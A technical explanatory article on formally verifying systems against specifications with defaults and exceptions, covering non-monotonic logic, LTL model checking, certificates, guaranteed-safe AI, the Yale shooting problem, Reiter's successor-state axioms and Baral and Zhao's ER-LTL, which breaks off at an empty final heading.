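# Verifying systems against specifications with exceptions: complexity and soundness

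## What it means to verify a system against rules with exceptions

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, such as a circuit, a program or a robot's controller, meets a specification, which is a set of requirements in a formal language. The program that searches for the proof is a verifier. Most verifiers are designed for requirements that hold in every circumstance. But the rules that people give to machines, and to each other, often hold only by default, with exceptions that have exceptions of their own. It is not obvious whether a verifier can still prove anything useful about a system under such rules, how much computation the proof would take, or whether the proof would remain valid after new information is added.

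A care-home robot, for example, must stay out of the bedrooms at night. It may enter a bedroom if the alarm there sounds, unless a carer is already in the room. On a given night, the initial conclusion is that the robot must stay out of room 12. When the alarm in room 12 sounds, that conclusion no longer holds. When a sensor then reports a carer at the bedside, it holds again. Each conclusion was correct for the facts known at the time.

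The rule about nights is a default, a rule that applies unless something defeats it. The alarm is an exception, and a set of requirements that contains defaults is a defeasible specification. A robot that answers the alarm has not broken the rule about nights. *Know your exceptions* (2024), which compares logics for such rules, states that exceptions do not falsify a defeasible generalisation. *Applications of Linear Defeasible Logic* (2019) separates defeasible rules, which support a conclusion of their own, from defeaters, which only block another rule's conclusion. The alarm is a defeater if it only means that the robot *may* go in. An exception saying that the robot *must* go in would replace the old requirement with a new one, which matters a good deal for proofs.

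### Conclusions that new facts can remove

A consequence relation is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. That is, for any sets of premises Σ and Σ′, if φ follows from Σ, then φ also follows from Σ ∪ Σ′. In classical logic, φ follows from Σ when φ is true in every possible situation in which all of Σ is true. Adding premises can only rule out some of these situations, and φ is still true in the rest, so classical logic is monotonic.

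In non-monotonic logics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) surveys, a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. One common method is to consider only the most normal situations, those with as few exceptions as the facts allow. These are the "minimal models" that caused the trouble in the Yale shooting problem. Before the alarm sounds, the most normal nights are quiet ones, and the robot must stay out on all of them. Once the alarm has sounded, quiet nights no longer fit the facts, and the most normal nights that do are ones on which the ban does not hold.

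Many non-monotonic logics keep a weaker form of monotonicity called Cautious Monotony. Under this property, if φ and ψ both follow from Σ, then ψ still follows from Σ ∪ {φ}. This is useful because a verifier can store an intermediate result and build on it without losing its other conclusions.

Rules can also conflict. Hard facts always override defaults. Between two defaults, many logics prefer the one with the more specific condition, so the carer rule overrides the alarm rule because "alarm and carer" is a special case of "alarm". Sometimes nothing settles the conflict. Suppose a second default tells the robot to bring medicine to the bedside on time, and a dose is due at three in the morning. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever follows from at least one acceptable way of applying the defaults, so it accepts both "go in" and "stay out". A sceptical reasoner accepts only what follows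 from every acceptable way, so it accepts neither. If a specification required everything a credulous reasoner accepts, the robot would have to both go in and stay out, which is impossible.

### Model checking and temporal logic

Model checking is the main automatic method for proving properties of systems that run over time. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with transitions between them, and specifies which basic statements ("it is night", "the robot is inside") are true in each state. Each path through the states is a trace, which represents one possible run of the system. The model checker determines whether every trace has the required property.

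The standard language for such properties is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary propositional logic: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Two formulas give the flavour:

- G(night → ¬inside): at every moment, if it is night, the robot is not in the room.
- G(alarm → F inside): whenever the alarm sounds, the robot is in the room then or at some later time.

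A finite part of a run is enough to violate the "night" formula, but not the "alarm" formula, because the robot could still arrive later. To check either formula, the model checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate it, and runs the automaton in step with the model of the system. Any trace that the combination accepts is a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the formula. If it accepts none, every run of the system satisfies the formula.

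LTL is monotonic, and nothing so far involves defaults. Once defaults are added, three questions are easy to confuse: what the rules require given the facts, whether a particular trace complies, and whether all traces of the system comply. We can answer the first question for room 12 without knowing anything about the robot. To answer the second, we compare a record, such as last night's log, with what the rules required at each moment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) defines safety for the plans of language-model agents in this second sense. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, and it is safe if the trace it produces satisfies an LTL formula under a semantics for finite traces. Checking this takes little computation, because a program can work backwards from the end of the trace and evaluate each part of the formula at each step. To answer the third question,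 we have to consider the whole controller and everything its surroundings might do.

A fast method for answering one of these questions is no evidence that the others can be answered quickly. Maher proved in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that, for one well-known logic of defaults, a program can draw all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set. Exceptions alone therefore need not make reasoning slow. But the theorem concerns what the rules require in a given situation, and a model checker has to deal with every situation the system can reach.

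### Sound verifiers, faithful specifications and certificates

A verifier is sound if it answers "satisfied" only when the system satisfies the formal specification. It is complete if it gives that answer whenever the system does. A program that never answers "satisfied" is trivially sound. For a finite model and an LTL formula, model checking is both sound and complete, because the search always ends with the right answer. In more general settings, completeness can be impossible. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant instance once the instances are complex enough, regardless of computing power. Such a verifier can still be sound.

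Neither property concerns whether a specification is faithful, meaning that it expresses what its writers intended. The formula G(night → ¬inside) may not be faithful, because a robot that is tidying room 12 when night begins violates it immediately, even though it entered during the day. If the writers only meant to forbid *entering* at night, they should have written something like G((night ∧ ¬inside) → X ¬inside). A sound verifier can prove either formula, but it cannot determine which one they intended.

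Translation by machine makes this worse, at least for now. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language were semantically correct. The same survey notes that such translations are usually well-formed, so a verifier will accept an incorrect one and return a proof about the wrong specification. The exact percentages should be treated with caution, since the survey gives seven of its nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty, but there is little doubt that mistranslation is a problem. Nora Ammann, who directs a programme on verified AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues more generally that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026). Exceptions make those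 specifications harder to get right, because each one can be stated incorrectly.

Soundness need not depend on trusting a large, complicated verifier. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that return a certificate with each output, which the user can check without repeating the computation. A counterexample trace is a certificate for the answer "violated" because anyone can replay it. For the answer "satisfied" on a property such as the night rule, the certificate can be an invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state, contains no forbidden state, and has no transition leading out of it. A checker can test these conditions one step of the system at a time, without searching through long runs.

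Certifying model checkers are an old idea now entering routine use. Kedar Namjoshi wrote about them in 2001, and *iSMC* (2026), which cites him, presents a model checker with interactive certification. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Froleyks, Yu and colleagues that introduced certificates to the hardware model checking competition. Defaults add to what a certificate must show. To certify that the night ban is in force at some moment, it must show that no exception applies, which is often harder to document than showing that one does.

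### New facts, new rules and the set of permitted traces

New information can be either a fact or a rule, and the two affect a proof quite differently. A new fact describes the situation, such as that the alarm is sounding. A new rule changes the specification, as when the manager decides that robots must ignore alarms during a fire drill.

We first consider facts, assuming that each state of a trace settles all the relevant ones. The conclusion "the robot must stay out of room 12" holds at some points in the night and not at others. A proof that the robot complies on *all* traces remains valid throughout, because the verifier already covered the traces with an alarm and those with both an alarm and a carer. When the alarm sounds, it only reveals which trace the robot is on.

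When the facts are only partly known, the verdict can depend on how the checker treats the missing ones. Suppose the sensor that detects carers is broken, the alarm sounds and the robot goes in. The log shows no carer. If the checker treats facts missing from the log as false, it finds that the robot complied, but that verdict would have to be reversed if a carer turned out to have been there. A stricter checker requires compliance under every way of filling in the missing facts. It would have withheld approval here, but when it does approve, the result is a stable guarantee, one that still holds after every addition of a stated kind, in this case any further fact about who was in the room.

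So fix the rules, their semantics (including how they settle conflicts) and the vocabulary of basic statements, and suppose that all the facts are known. Every trace then either complies or does not. A defeasible specification simply picks out a set of traces, just as an LTL formula does. The care-home rules pick out the traces that satisfy

G((night ∧ (¬alarm ∨ carer)) → ¬inside)

and this is an ordinary monotonic constraint that any LTL model checker accepts. Translating defaults into such constraints before checking is called compilation. (The result inherits the problem of faithfulness. Under this formula a robot that has rightly answered an alarm is in violation the moment a carer joins it.)

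Specifications with exceptions are non-monotonic in how the set of permitted traces changes when somebody edits the rules. Adding a constraint to an LTL specification can only shrink this set, so the old proof remains valid and the verifier has only the new constraint left to check. Adding a rule to a defeasible specification can shrink the set, enlarge it, or replace some traces with others. Suppose the specification contains only the night ban, and the robot has been proved never to enter at night. Adding permission to answer alarms enlarges the set, so the proof still shows that the robot complies. Adding a duty to answer alarms removes the traces in which the robot sits idle while the alarm rings. The robot still never enters at night, but proving this no longer shows that it meets the specification.

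The main question, then, is how much work verification takes. Someone has to compute the set and describe it in a monotonic language. If many exceptions interact, the description may be far longer than the original rules. The chosen language may also be unable to express the set. For example, no LTL formula captures "the robot reports at every second step, whatever it does in between", though an automaton does so easily. When the rules change, some or all of this work must be redone.

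### Measuring the cost

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory they need grows with input size in the worst case. The classes below recur throughout the literature on defaults.

| Class | What puts a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves it in time that grows as a polynomial of the input size | Does this finite trace satisfy this LTL formula? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast program can check | Is there a combination of facts that makes this propositional formula true? |
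| coNP | Every "no" has such a certificate | Is this propositional formula true under all combinations of facts? |
| Σ2p | The question has the form "exists-forall" | Can we set some switches so that the formula is true however the others stand? |
| Π2p | The question has the form "forall-exists" | However someone sets those switches, can we set the others so that the formula is true? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory is enough, though the time may be exponential | Do all traces of this system satisfy this LTL formula? |
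| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory is enough | Do two regular expressions with a squaring operator match the same strings? |

Σ2p and Π2p form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes in which each level adds one more alternation between "exists" and "for all". A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers expect P, NP, the second level and PSPACE to be different, but nobody has proved it.

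The second level of the polynomial hierarchy matters here because applying a set of defaults requires finding an acceptable selection of them (exists) and showing that nothing in the situation defeats it (for all). Reasoning in Reiter's default logic, the classic formalism of this type, has the full complexity of the second level.

Verification without defaults is the baseline for comparison, and it is already hard. LTL model checking and satisfiability are PSPACE-complete, a result that *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* (Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002) treats as well known. *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* (Bauland, Schneider and colleagues) credits Sistla and Clarke (1985) with showing that satisfiability can drop to NP-complete when fewer temporal operators are allowed. Engineers still use model checkers every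 day, because the running time is exponential only in the length of the formula, which tends to be short. For a fixed formula, it grows linearly with the number of states and transitions in the model. If adding defaults raised the complexity from PSPACE-complete to EXPSPACE-complete, verification would be provably harder, because the two classes are known to differ.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

One research agenda in AI safety depends on the answers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers equip AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. These rest on a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which supplies an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. People would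 not have to understand the system or the proof, only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. But they would have to get the specification right, and realistic specifications contain rules that give way to other rules. For self-driving cars, the paper suggests a "rulebook", an ordered set of rules, together with a smaller core specification for conditions outside the planned scenarios. ARIA's programme pursues related aims, and Ammann wants its tools to store proofs in a database where people can add new facts without rechecking everything. If the constraints are monotonic, a stored theorem remains a theorem whatever anyone adds, but with defaults someone must also prove that the additions cannot trigger an exception.

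## The Yale shooting problem: a correct proof about the wrong specification

The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for must describe what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. The second part is harder than it sounds. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of John, who wakes up and then eats breakfast. An axiom about waking up implies that John is awake before breakfast, but not that he is still awake afterwards, because in classical logic an event can change any fact unless an axiom rules this out.

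We could add an axiom that eating does not send people to sleep, another that it does not change the color of the kitchen, and so on. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who described the difficulty in 1969, called these frame axioms. The frame problem is having to write so many of them. With 50 actions and 200 facts, there are 10,000 action-fact pairs. Each pair may need two axioms, one for a true fact that stays true and one for a false fact that stays false, so we might have to write up to 20,000 axioms, nearly all of which would be trivial.

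*On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses the same problem in software. A procedure that withdraws money from one account should leave every other account unchanged. If the specification omits this requirement, a program that also empties the other accounts satisfies it.

The natural remedy is a single default: facts persist unless an action changes them. The difficulty lies in giving this sentence a formal meaning.

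### Circumscription

McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, tried to do so by minimising abnormality. A fact is abnormal with respect to an action in a given situation if taking the action in that situation makes the fact stop being true. The default then becomes an ordinary axiom: a fact that holds before an action, and is not abnormal with respect to it, still holds afterwards. On its own the axiom is useless, because it allows every fact to be abnormal.

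Circumscription keeps only the minimal models, those with as few abnormalities as the axioms allow. TU Dresden's lecture *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) gives the example of a bird called Tweety and the axiom that all birds that are not abnormal fly. In classical logic we cannot conclude that Tweety flies, because Tweety might be abnormal. Circumscription discards the models in which Tweety is abnormal, because the axioms don't require it, and Tweety flies in all the rest.

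"As few as possible" refers to sets here, not to numbers. A model is minimal if no other model of the axioms has only some of its abnormalities and no new ones. A conclusion follows from the circumscribed axioms if it is true in every minimal model, so this is a form of sceptical consequence. (Even for propositional formulas, deciding what follows is Π2p-complete.)

McCarthy applied the method to a world of blocks that a robot can move and paint, hoping to show that painting a block leaves it where it is. According to Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, this hope was mistaken, and Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, used a much simpler example to prove that minimising change can fail.

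### Load, wait, shoot

A man, whom later accounts call Fred, is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots him. Hanks and McDermott describe this with four axioms, given here in words:

1. Fred is alive in the initial situation, S0.
2. After "load", the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, then Fred is dead after "shoot", and "alive" is abnormal with respect to "shoot" in that situation.
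4. Any fact that holds before an action, and is not abnormal with respect to it in that situation, still holds afterwards.

S1 is the situation after loading, S2 the one after waiting, and S3 the one after the shot. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should still be loaded in S2. Fred should therefore be dead in S3, but the axioms have two minimal models.

| | Intended model | Unintended model |
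|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| S1, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after the shot | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Abnormality | "alive", with respect to the shot | "loaded", with respect to the wait |

In the unintended model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. This violates none of the axioms, because axiom 3 applies only to a loaded gun and axiom 4 allows a fact to lapse if it is abnormal, as "loaded" is in this model.

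The model is also minimal. It has one abnormality in the course of these events, and no model has none. The gun is loaded at S1. If it is still loaded at S2, then "alive" is abnormal with respect to the shot, by axiom 3. If it is not, then "loaded" is abnormal with respect to the wait, by axiom 4. Counting abnormalities instead of comparing sets would not rule the model out either, since each model has exactly one.

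Fred's death is therefore not a sceptical consequence of the axioms. As Hanks and McDermott point out, it does follow that Fred is alive and the gun is loaded at S1, and that Fred is alive at S2. We learn only that Fred is alive or dead at S3.

They trace the two models to the order in which we assume that things are normal. If we work forwards from S0, we assume that waiting is normal, so the gun stays loaded and the shot has to be the abnormal event. If we work backwards from the end, we assume that the shot is normal, so Fred survives it. By axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded, so the wait has to be the abnormal event. People reason about causes in the forward direction, but nothing in circumscription favours that direction.

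When the care-home robot had to choose between delivering medicine and staying out of room 12, two defaults conflicted. The Yale example has only one default, but applying it at one time conflicts with applying it at another, so the problem is hard to spot by reading the rules.

Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's non-monotonic logic. Lifschitz later noted a gap in this part of their argument. They had tested a default about abnormality instead of the frame default, Reiter's own 1980 formalization of "facts persist". Suppose we use the frame default and also make axiom 3 a one-way rule, which lets us infer Fred's death from a loaded gun but not infer from his survival that the gun was unloaded. The backward argument then cannot start, and Fred's death follows. The problem therefore came from one way of formalizing the English default, not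 from the default itself.

### What a sound verifier would answer

If we asked a sound and complete verifier for circumscribed axioms whether Fred is dead at S3 in every minimal model, it would return "no", with the unintended model as a certificate. The proof would be correct, but the specification is not faithful, because it allows the gun to become unloaded without anyone unloading it, which its writers did not believe could happen.

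How dangerous this is depends on what the safety rule requires to be proved. If the rule forbids only plans that provably kill someone, it allows load, wait, shoot. If it requires a proof that nobody dies, it rejects the plan, because Fred's survival does not follow from the axioms either. But even this stricter rule would not protect Fred under a semantics in which the unintended model was the only minimal one.

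Researchers soon proposed repairs. Yoav Shoham suggested preferring the models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which leaves only the intended model. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that an author could write such a preference into the axioms. Hanks and McDermott objected that the preference was now the real theory, and that the circumscription axiom merely restated it in a more complicated form. The preference also would not suit every case. If the wait before the shot lasted years, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

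By 1989 there had been so many responses to the Yale shooting problem that Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, wondered what another could add. They proposed a response in which whether a situation is abnormal does not depend on how it came about.

For verification, I think Hanks and McDermott's most serious complaint is that it can be very hard to work out what a circumscription axiom implies in a reasonably large theory. Four axioms about a gun surprised experts, so an engineer with four hundred axioms has little chance of noticing an unintended model by inspection.

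### Reiter's successor-state axioms

Andrew Haas in 1987, and then Schubert (1990) in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, avoided minimal models by writing axioms that list every action that can cause a given change. In Schubert's example, a robot that is holding an object stops holding it only by putting it down, so if the robot does anything else, it must still be holding the object. Schubert called these explanation-closure axioms, and each one replaces the separate frame axioms for all the irrelevant actions.

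Reiter (1991) made the method systematic in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* credits him with showing how to derive the closure axioms from the effect axioms, which describe what each action changes, and how to combine the two into "if and only if" statements. The procedure has three steps.

1. For each fact, collect the effect axioms that make it true or false. "Load" makes "loaded" true, and nothing makes it false. Nothing makes "alive" true, and "shoot" makes it false if the gun is loaded.
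2. Assume that these lists are complete, so that the fact never changes in any other way.
3. Write one successor-state axiom for each fact F:

F(after a) ⟺ a makes F true ∨ (F now ∧ a does not make F false)

For the Yale example this gives:

- loaded(after a) ⟺ a = load ∨ loaded(now)
- alive(after a) ⟺ alive(now) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(now))

Fred's death now follows by ordinary deduction. The action that leads to S1 is "load", so the gun is loaded at S1. By the axiom for "loaded", it is still loaded at S2, whatever the action in between. The next action is "shoot" and the gun is loaded, so by the axiom for "alive", Fred is not alive at S3. The unintended model is now ruled out because it violates the axiom for "loaded" during the wait.

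This way of compiling the default is cheap. There is one axiom per fact, and their total length grows with the number of effect axioms, not with the number of pairs of actions and facts. When the facts are finite in number, the axioms determine the next state from the current state and the action, which is just what a model checker needs. In LTL the first one reads G(X loaded ↔ (load ∨ loaded)), where "load" is true whenever somebody is loading the gun. (Exceptions in the robot's temporal goals, as opposed to its world, need a translation of their own.)

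*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, which successor-state axioms solve, from the inferential one, which they do not. To compute the whole state after an action, a program still has to apply an axiom to every fact, including those that stay the same. Course slides from York University also describe the representational problem as solved only for deterministic actions. A successor-state axiom cannot describe a coin flip, because its right-hand side has to determine the outcome.

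### What happens when the list of causes is incomplete

The compilation depends on the completeness assumption in step 2, which no verifier can check from the axioms alone. An effect axiom such as "after loading, the gun is loaded" leaves open what else might load or unload the gun, whereas a successor-state axiom treats the listed causes as the only ones. The Yale axioms omit the fact that firing a gun uses up the bullet, so once compiled, they imply that a loaded gun stays loaded forever, however often somebody fires it.

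Suppose we add an action, "unload", with the effect that the gun is not loaded afterwards. We cannot simply put this new effect axiom next to the old successor-state axioms. If somebody unloads a loaded gun, the old axiom for "loaded" implies that it is still loaded, and the new effect axiom implies that it is not. Everything follows from a contradiction, including that Fred is both alive and dead. We have to go back to step 1 and generate the axiom again:

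loaded(after a) ⟺ a = load ∨ (loaded(now) ∧ a ≠ unload)

Any proof that used the old axiom now needs rechecking. Fred's death can still be proved, but the proof needs one more premise, that waiting is not the same action as unloading. The theorem that a loaded gun always stays loaded no longer holds. The axiom for "alive" has not changed, so proofs that used only that axiom remain valid. A tool that records which axioms each proof depends on could limit the rechecking to proofs that used the old axiom.

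New facts are easier to handle if they are compatible with the axioms. If we learn that the gun was already loaded at S0, every earlier proof still holds. But suppose somebody sees Fred walking about after the shot. Under circumscription, only the unintended model fits this observation, so we sensibly conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait. The compiled axioms contradict the observation. Their guarantees are stable because they rule out unexpected changes in advance, so a system that relies on them needs another way to detect when the world no longer matches its model.

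### Indirect effects

Some changes are consequences of other changes, and no effect axiom lists them. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, gives the example of a power plant's water supply. Under a general constraint, water enters a container called the header if the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on. When an operator turns on the pump, the only effect axiom for that action makes the pump "on", and the water entering the header has to be derived from the constraint.

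Again, minimising change gives too many models. In the intended model water enters the header, but the constraint also holds in a model where the power supply fails at that moment and in one where the pump breaks.

McIlraith solves this by reading the constraint in one direction only, as a statement about what causes water to enter the header, so that it cannot be a reason for the pump to break. An automatic procedure then compiles the constraints and effect axioms into successor-state axioms. The procedure works only for theories in which, roughly, no fact depends on itself through a loop of constraints, which explains the "Sometimes" in the paper's title.

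McIlraith also proved that, given a consistency assumption, a version of circumscription with priorities yields the same axioms. When there are no indirect effects, these are exactly Reiter's successor-state axioms, so minimisation with suitable priorities leads to the axioms that Reiter wrote down directly.

Engineers have sometimes kept the frame default when actions have many indirect effects. Lifschitz describes a program from 2001 that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space after several parts of its control system had failed. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch, and its other effects follow from rules about the rest of the system. Extending explanation closure to such cases is not straightforward, so the program's developers used a version of Reiter's frame default and a solver for logic programs to do the reasoning.

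## An office robot's errands: exceptions translated into temporal logic

Successor-state axioms compile the default that facts about the world persist. The instructions people give an agent also contain defaults, and people often change those instructions while the agent is working. Baral and Zhao (2007), in *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics for Goal Specification*, give the example of an agent whose goal is to keep p true in every state, and who later realises that p may be false under certain conditions. In LTL, somebody would have to withdraw the goal and write a new one. N-LTL, their simple extension of LTL, lets people add the exception without changing the original goal.

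An exception in N-LTL can be weak, which only stops the default from applying, or strong, which requires the opposite of the default. Whoever writes a rule has to declare in advance which kind of exception it will have. *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics that Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals* (Baral and Zhao, 2008) removes this restriction in a second language, ER-LTL (for "exceptions and revisions"). Its strategy comes from Reiter. People write in a non-monotonic surface language, and a program compiles it into a logic that is easier to reason in, here LTL.

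### Rules with labels

An ER-LTL specification is a finite set of rules of the form

⟨h : [r](f1 ⇝ f2)⟩

The part after the colon means that normally, if f1 is true, f2 must be true. The label r is a name that later rules can refer to, and every rule with r in front of its colon is an exception to this default. The head h is either the name of the default that this rule is an exception to or, if the rule is one of the agent's goals, the reserved symbol g. Both f1 and f2 may contain temporal operators and further labelled defaults.

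A label depends on all the labels that occur in the bodies of its exceptions, and on whatever those labels depend on. A specification is loop-free if no label depends on itself. This excludes pairs of defaults that are exceptions to each other, so the question of credulous or sceptical consequence never arises. Every loop-free specification has a single translation, Tr, which starts from the exceptions that have no exceptions of their own:

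1. Take a default [r](c0 ⇝ d0) whose exceptions have the conditions c1, …, ck and the demands d1, …, dk, all of them already in plain LTL.
2. Replace it with (c0 ∧ ¬c1 ∧ … ∧ ¬ck → d0) ∧ (c0 ∧ c1 → d1) ∧ … ∧ (c0 ∧ ck → dk). If the default is the whole body of a rule, split the rule into k + 1 rules in the same way, all with the old head.
3. Repeat until no labels remain, and join the rules for g with "and".

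We can write the care-home rules in this language, using ⊤ for a formula that is always true:

- ⟨g : [r0](⊤ ⇝ G [r1](night ⇝ ¬inside))⟩
- ⟨r1 : [r2](alarm ⇝ ⊤)⟩
- ⟨r2 : [r3](carer ⇝ ¬inside)⟩

After simplification, Tr gives G((night ∧ (¬alarm ∨ carer)) → ¬inside), the formula we wrote by hand earlier. The last rule has to repeat the ban because in ER-LTL an exception to an exception does not restore the original default. If the rule were "carer ⇝ ⊤", the robot could enter during an alarm whether or not a carer was there.

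### Coffee, tea and a new machine

In Baral and Zhao's main example, John has a robot that runs errands in his office. He asks it for coffee, then remembers that the coffee machine was broken the day before and tells the robot that tea would be fine if the machine is still broken. A colleague calls to say he has ordered a new coffee machine, and John adds that he wants coffee if it has arrived. Finally, John remembers that he takes extra sugar in his tea, and that the robot should set the tea machine to "very hot" just before getting the tea.

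The table shows the specification after each rule. I write "stuck" for broken ∧ ¬newMachine.

| Rule added | Whole specification in LTL |
|---|---|
| ⟨g : [r0](⊤ ⇝ F(coffee ∧ F back))⟩ | F(coffee ∧ F back) |
| ⟨r0 : [r1](⊤ ⇝ F([r2](⊤ ⇝ coffee) ∧ F back))⟩ | unchanged |
| ⟨r2 : [r3](broken ⇝ tea)⟩ | F((¬broken → coffee) ∧ (broken → tea) ∧ F back) |
| ⟨r3 : [r4](newMachine ⇝ coffee)⟩ | F((stuck → tea) ∧ (¬stuck → coffee) ∧ F back) |
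| ⟨r3 : [r5](¬newMachine ⇝ hot ∧ X(tea ∧ sugar))⟩ | F((stuck → hot ∧ X(tea ∧ sugar)) ∧ (¬stuck → coffee) ∧ F back) |

The rule in the second row is an exception that always applies, so it completely replaces the original goal. It requires the same thing but attaches the label r2 to "coffee", and John needs that label to refer to the drink alone.

The fourth row shows how the translation handles an exception to an exception. The tea rule has one exception, newMachine, so step 2 splits the rule into "broken ∧ ¬newMachine ⇝ tea" and "broken ∧ newMachine ⇝ coffee". Both are now exceptions to the default "coffee", so the default applies only if the old machine works. The specification therefore requires coffee if the old machine works or the new one has arrived, and tea otherwise.

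John never had to retract anything, which was the purpose of the language, but none of his changes of mind preserves an earlier proof. Suppose we have proved that the robot always fetches coffee, from a café if necessary. After the third row, this robot can violate the specification because the formula requires tea when the machine is broken. John only said that tea would be fine, so "broken ⇝ tea ∨ coffee" would have been more faithful. The last row also loosens the order of events. "F back" now applies when the robot sets the temperature, one step before it has the tea, so the formula no longer requires the robot to come back *with* the tea.

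A new rule is harder to handle if it arrives after the robot has set out. For this case, Zhao (2010), in *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents*, proposes to "progress" the ER-LTL specification, which means working out what remains of the goal after the steps the agent has already taken.

### Losing a conclusion but not the proof

One specification entails another in ER-LTL if the LTL translation of the one entails the LTL translation of the other. Baral and Zhao use two rules to show that this relation is non-monotonic:

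- ⟨g : [r1](⊤ ⇝ G p)⟩
- ⟨r1 : [r2](F q ⇝ F q)⟩

The goal alone translates to G p ("always p"). Adding the exception gives (¬F q → G p) ∧ (F q → F q), which is equivalent to F q ∨ G p ("eventually q, or always p") and no longer entails G p.

Both translations are ordinary LTL formulas, so the non-monotonicity comes from Tr. When a rule is added, Tr may produce an entirely different formula instead of adding a conjunct to the existing one.

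A robot that we have proved to satisfy G p also satisfies the new specification, F q ∨ G p, so we don't need to verify it again. The only loss is that we can no longer conclude that p is always true just from knowing that a robot meets its specification. This matters if an engineer has designed another machine on the assumption that p never fails. That machine is still safe next to the old robot, but it may not be safe next to a replacement verified only against the new specification.

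The position of a label also matters. Here the exception applies to the whole of "always p", so if q is true at any moment, however late, p may fail at any time during the run. If the intent is that p may be false only while q is true, the label should go inside the "always", as it does in the night rule.

### Which additions preserve a proof

Baral and Zhao call an addition a weakening if the old specification entails the new one, so that existing proofs remain valid, and a strengthening if the new one entails the old. Their Proposition 3 states that we can recognise some additions of both kinds by their form:

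- (a) Adding ⟨h : [r](f ⇝ ⊤)⟩ weakens any specification, whatever h is.
- (b) Adding ⟨g : [r](f1 ⇝ f2)⟩ strengthens any specification.

Part (b) is correct. A rule for g adds conjuncts to the formula without changing the existing ones, because it is not an exception to anything.

Part (a) is false as stated, because the grammar allows labelled defaults under a negation. The goal ⟨g : [r0](⊤ ⇝ ¬[r1](⊤ ⇝ p))⟩ translates to ¬p. Adding the exception ⟨r1 : [r2](q ⇝ ⊤)⟩ changes the part under the negation from p to (¬q → p) ∧ (q → ⊤), which is equivalent to p ∨ q, so the whole specification becomes ¬p ∧ ¬q. A system in which p is false and q is true complied with the original specification but violates the new one, even though the exception appears harmless. The same problem arises when an exception relaxes the condition of a rule, because the rule then applies more often.

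Reusing a label can have this effect even without a negation. Suppose a specification consists of ⟨g : [r](m ⇝ p)⟩ and ⟨r : [s](u ⇝ w)⟩, so that w is required when m and u are both true. Suppose we then add the rule ⟨g : [r](⊤ ⇝ ⊤)⟩, which requires nothing on its own. Because it has the label r, it inherits the exception, and so w is now required whenever u is true, even if m is false.

Part (a) holds if no labelled default appears under a negation or in a condition, and the new rule's label has no exceptions yet. A program can check both requirements by reading the rules. With these requirements, the proposition is useful because it identifies a class of rules that can be added without invalidating the original proof.

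### Exceptions with incompatible demands

Suppose that after his first change of mind, John adds that he doesn't want tea after five o'clock: ⟨r2 : [r6](late ⇝ ¬tea)⟩. The specification becomes

F((¬broken ∧ ¬late → coffee) ∧ (broken → tea) ∧ (late → ¬tea) ∧ F back)

When the machine is broken and it is after five, both exceptions apply, so the robot must get tea and not get tea. Because of the F, it can still comply at another moment when only one exception applies, but if John asks at six and nobody repairs the machine, no robot can comply. If the default were inside a G, a single moment when both exceptions apply would make the whole trace a violation.

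ER-LTL imposes both demands. It does not give priority to the more specific rule or leave the conflict open, as a sceptical reasoner would. For verification, this is at least a safe way to fail, because the model checker reports a violation and produces the trace on which the exceptions conflict. The author can then resolve the conflict by changing the new condition to "late ∧ ¬broken".

A weak exception also leaves other exceptions in force. In another of Baral and Zhao's examples, birds normally fly, penguins do not, flying penguins do, and wounded birds may or may not fly. Under the translation, a wounded flying penguin must fly, because the exception for wounded birds suspends only the general default that birds fly.

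### How long the formula becomes

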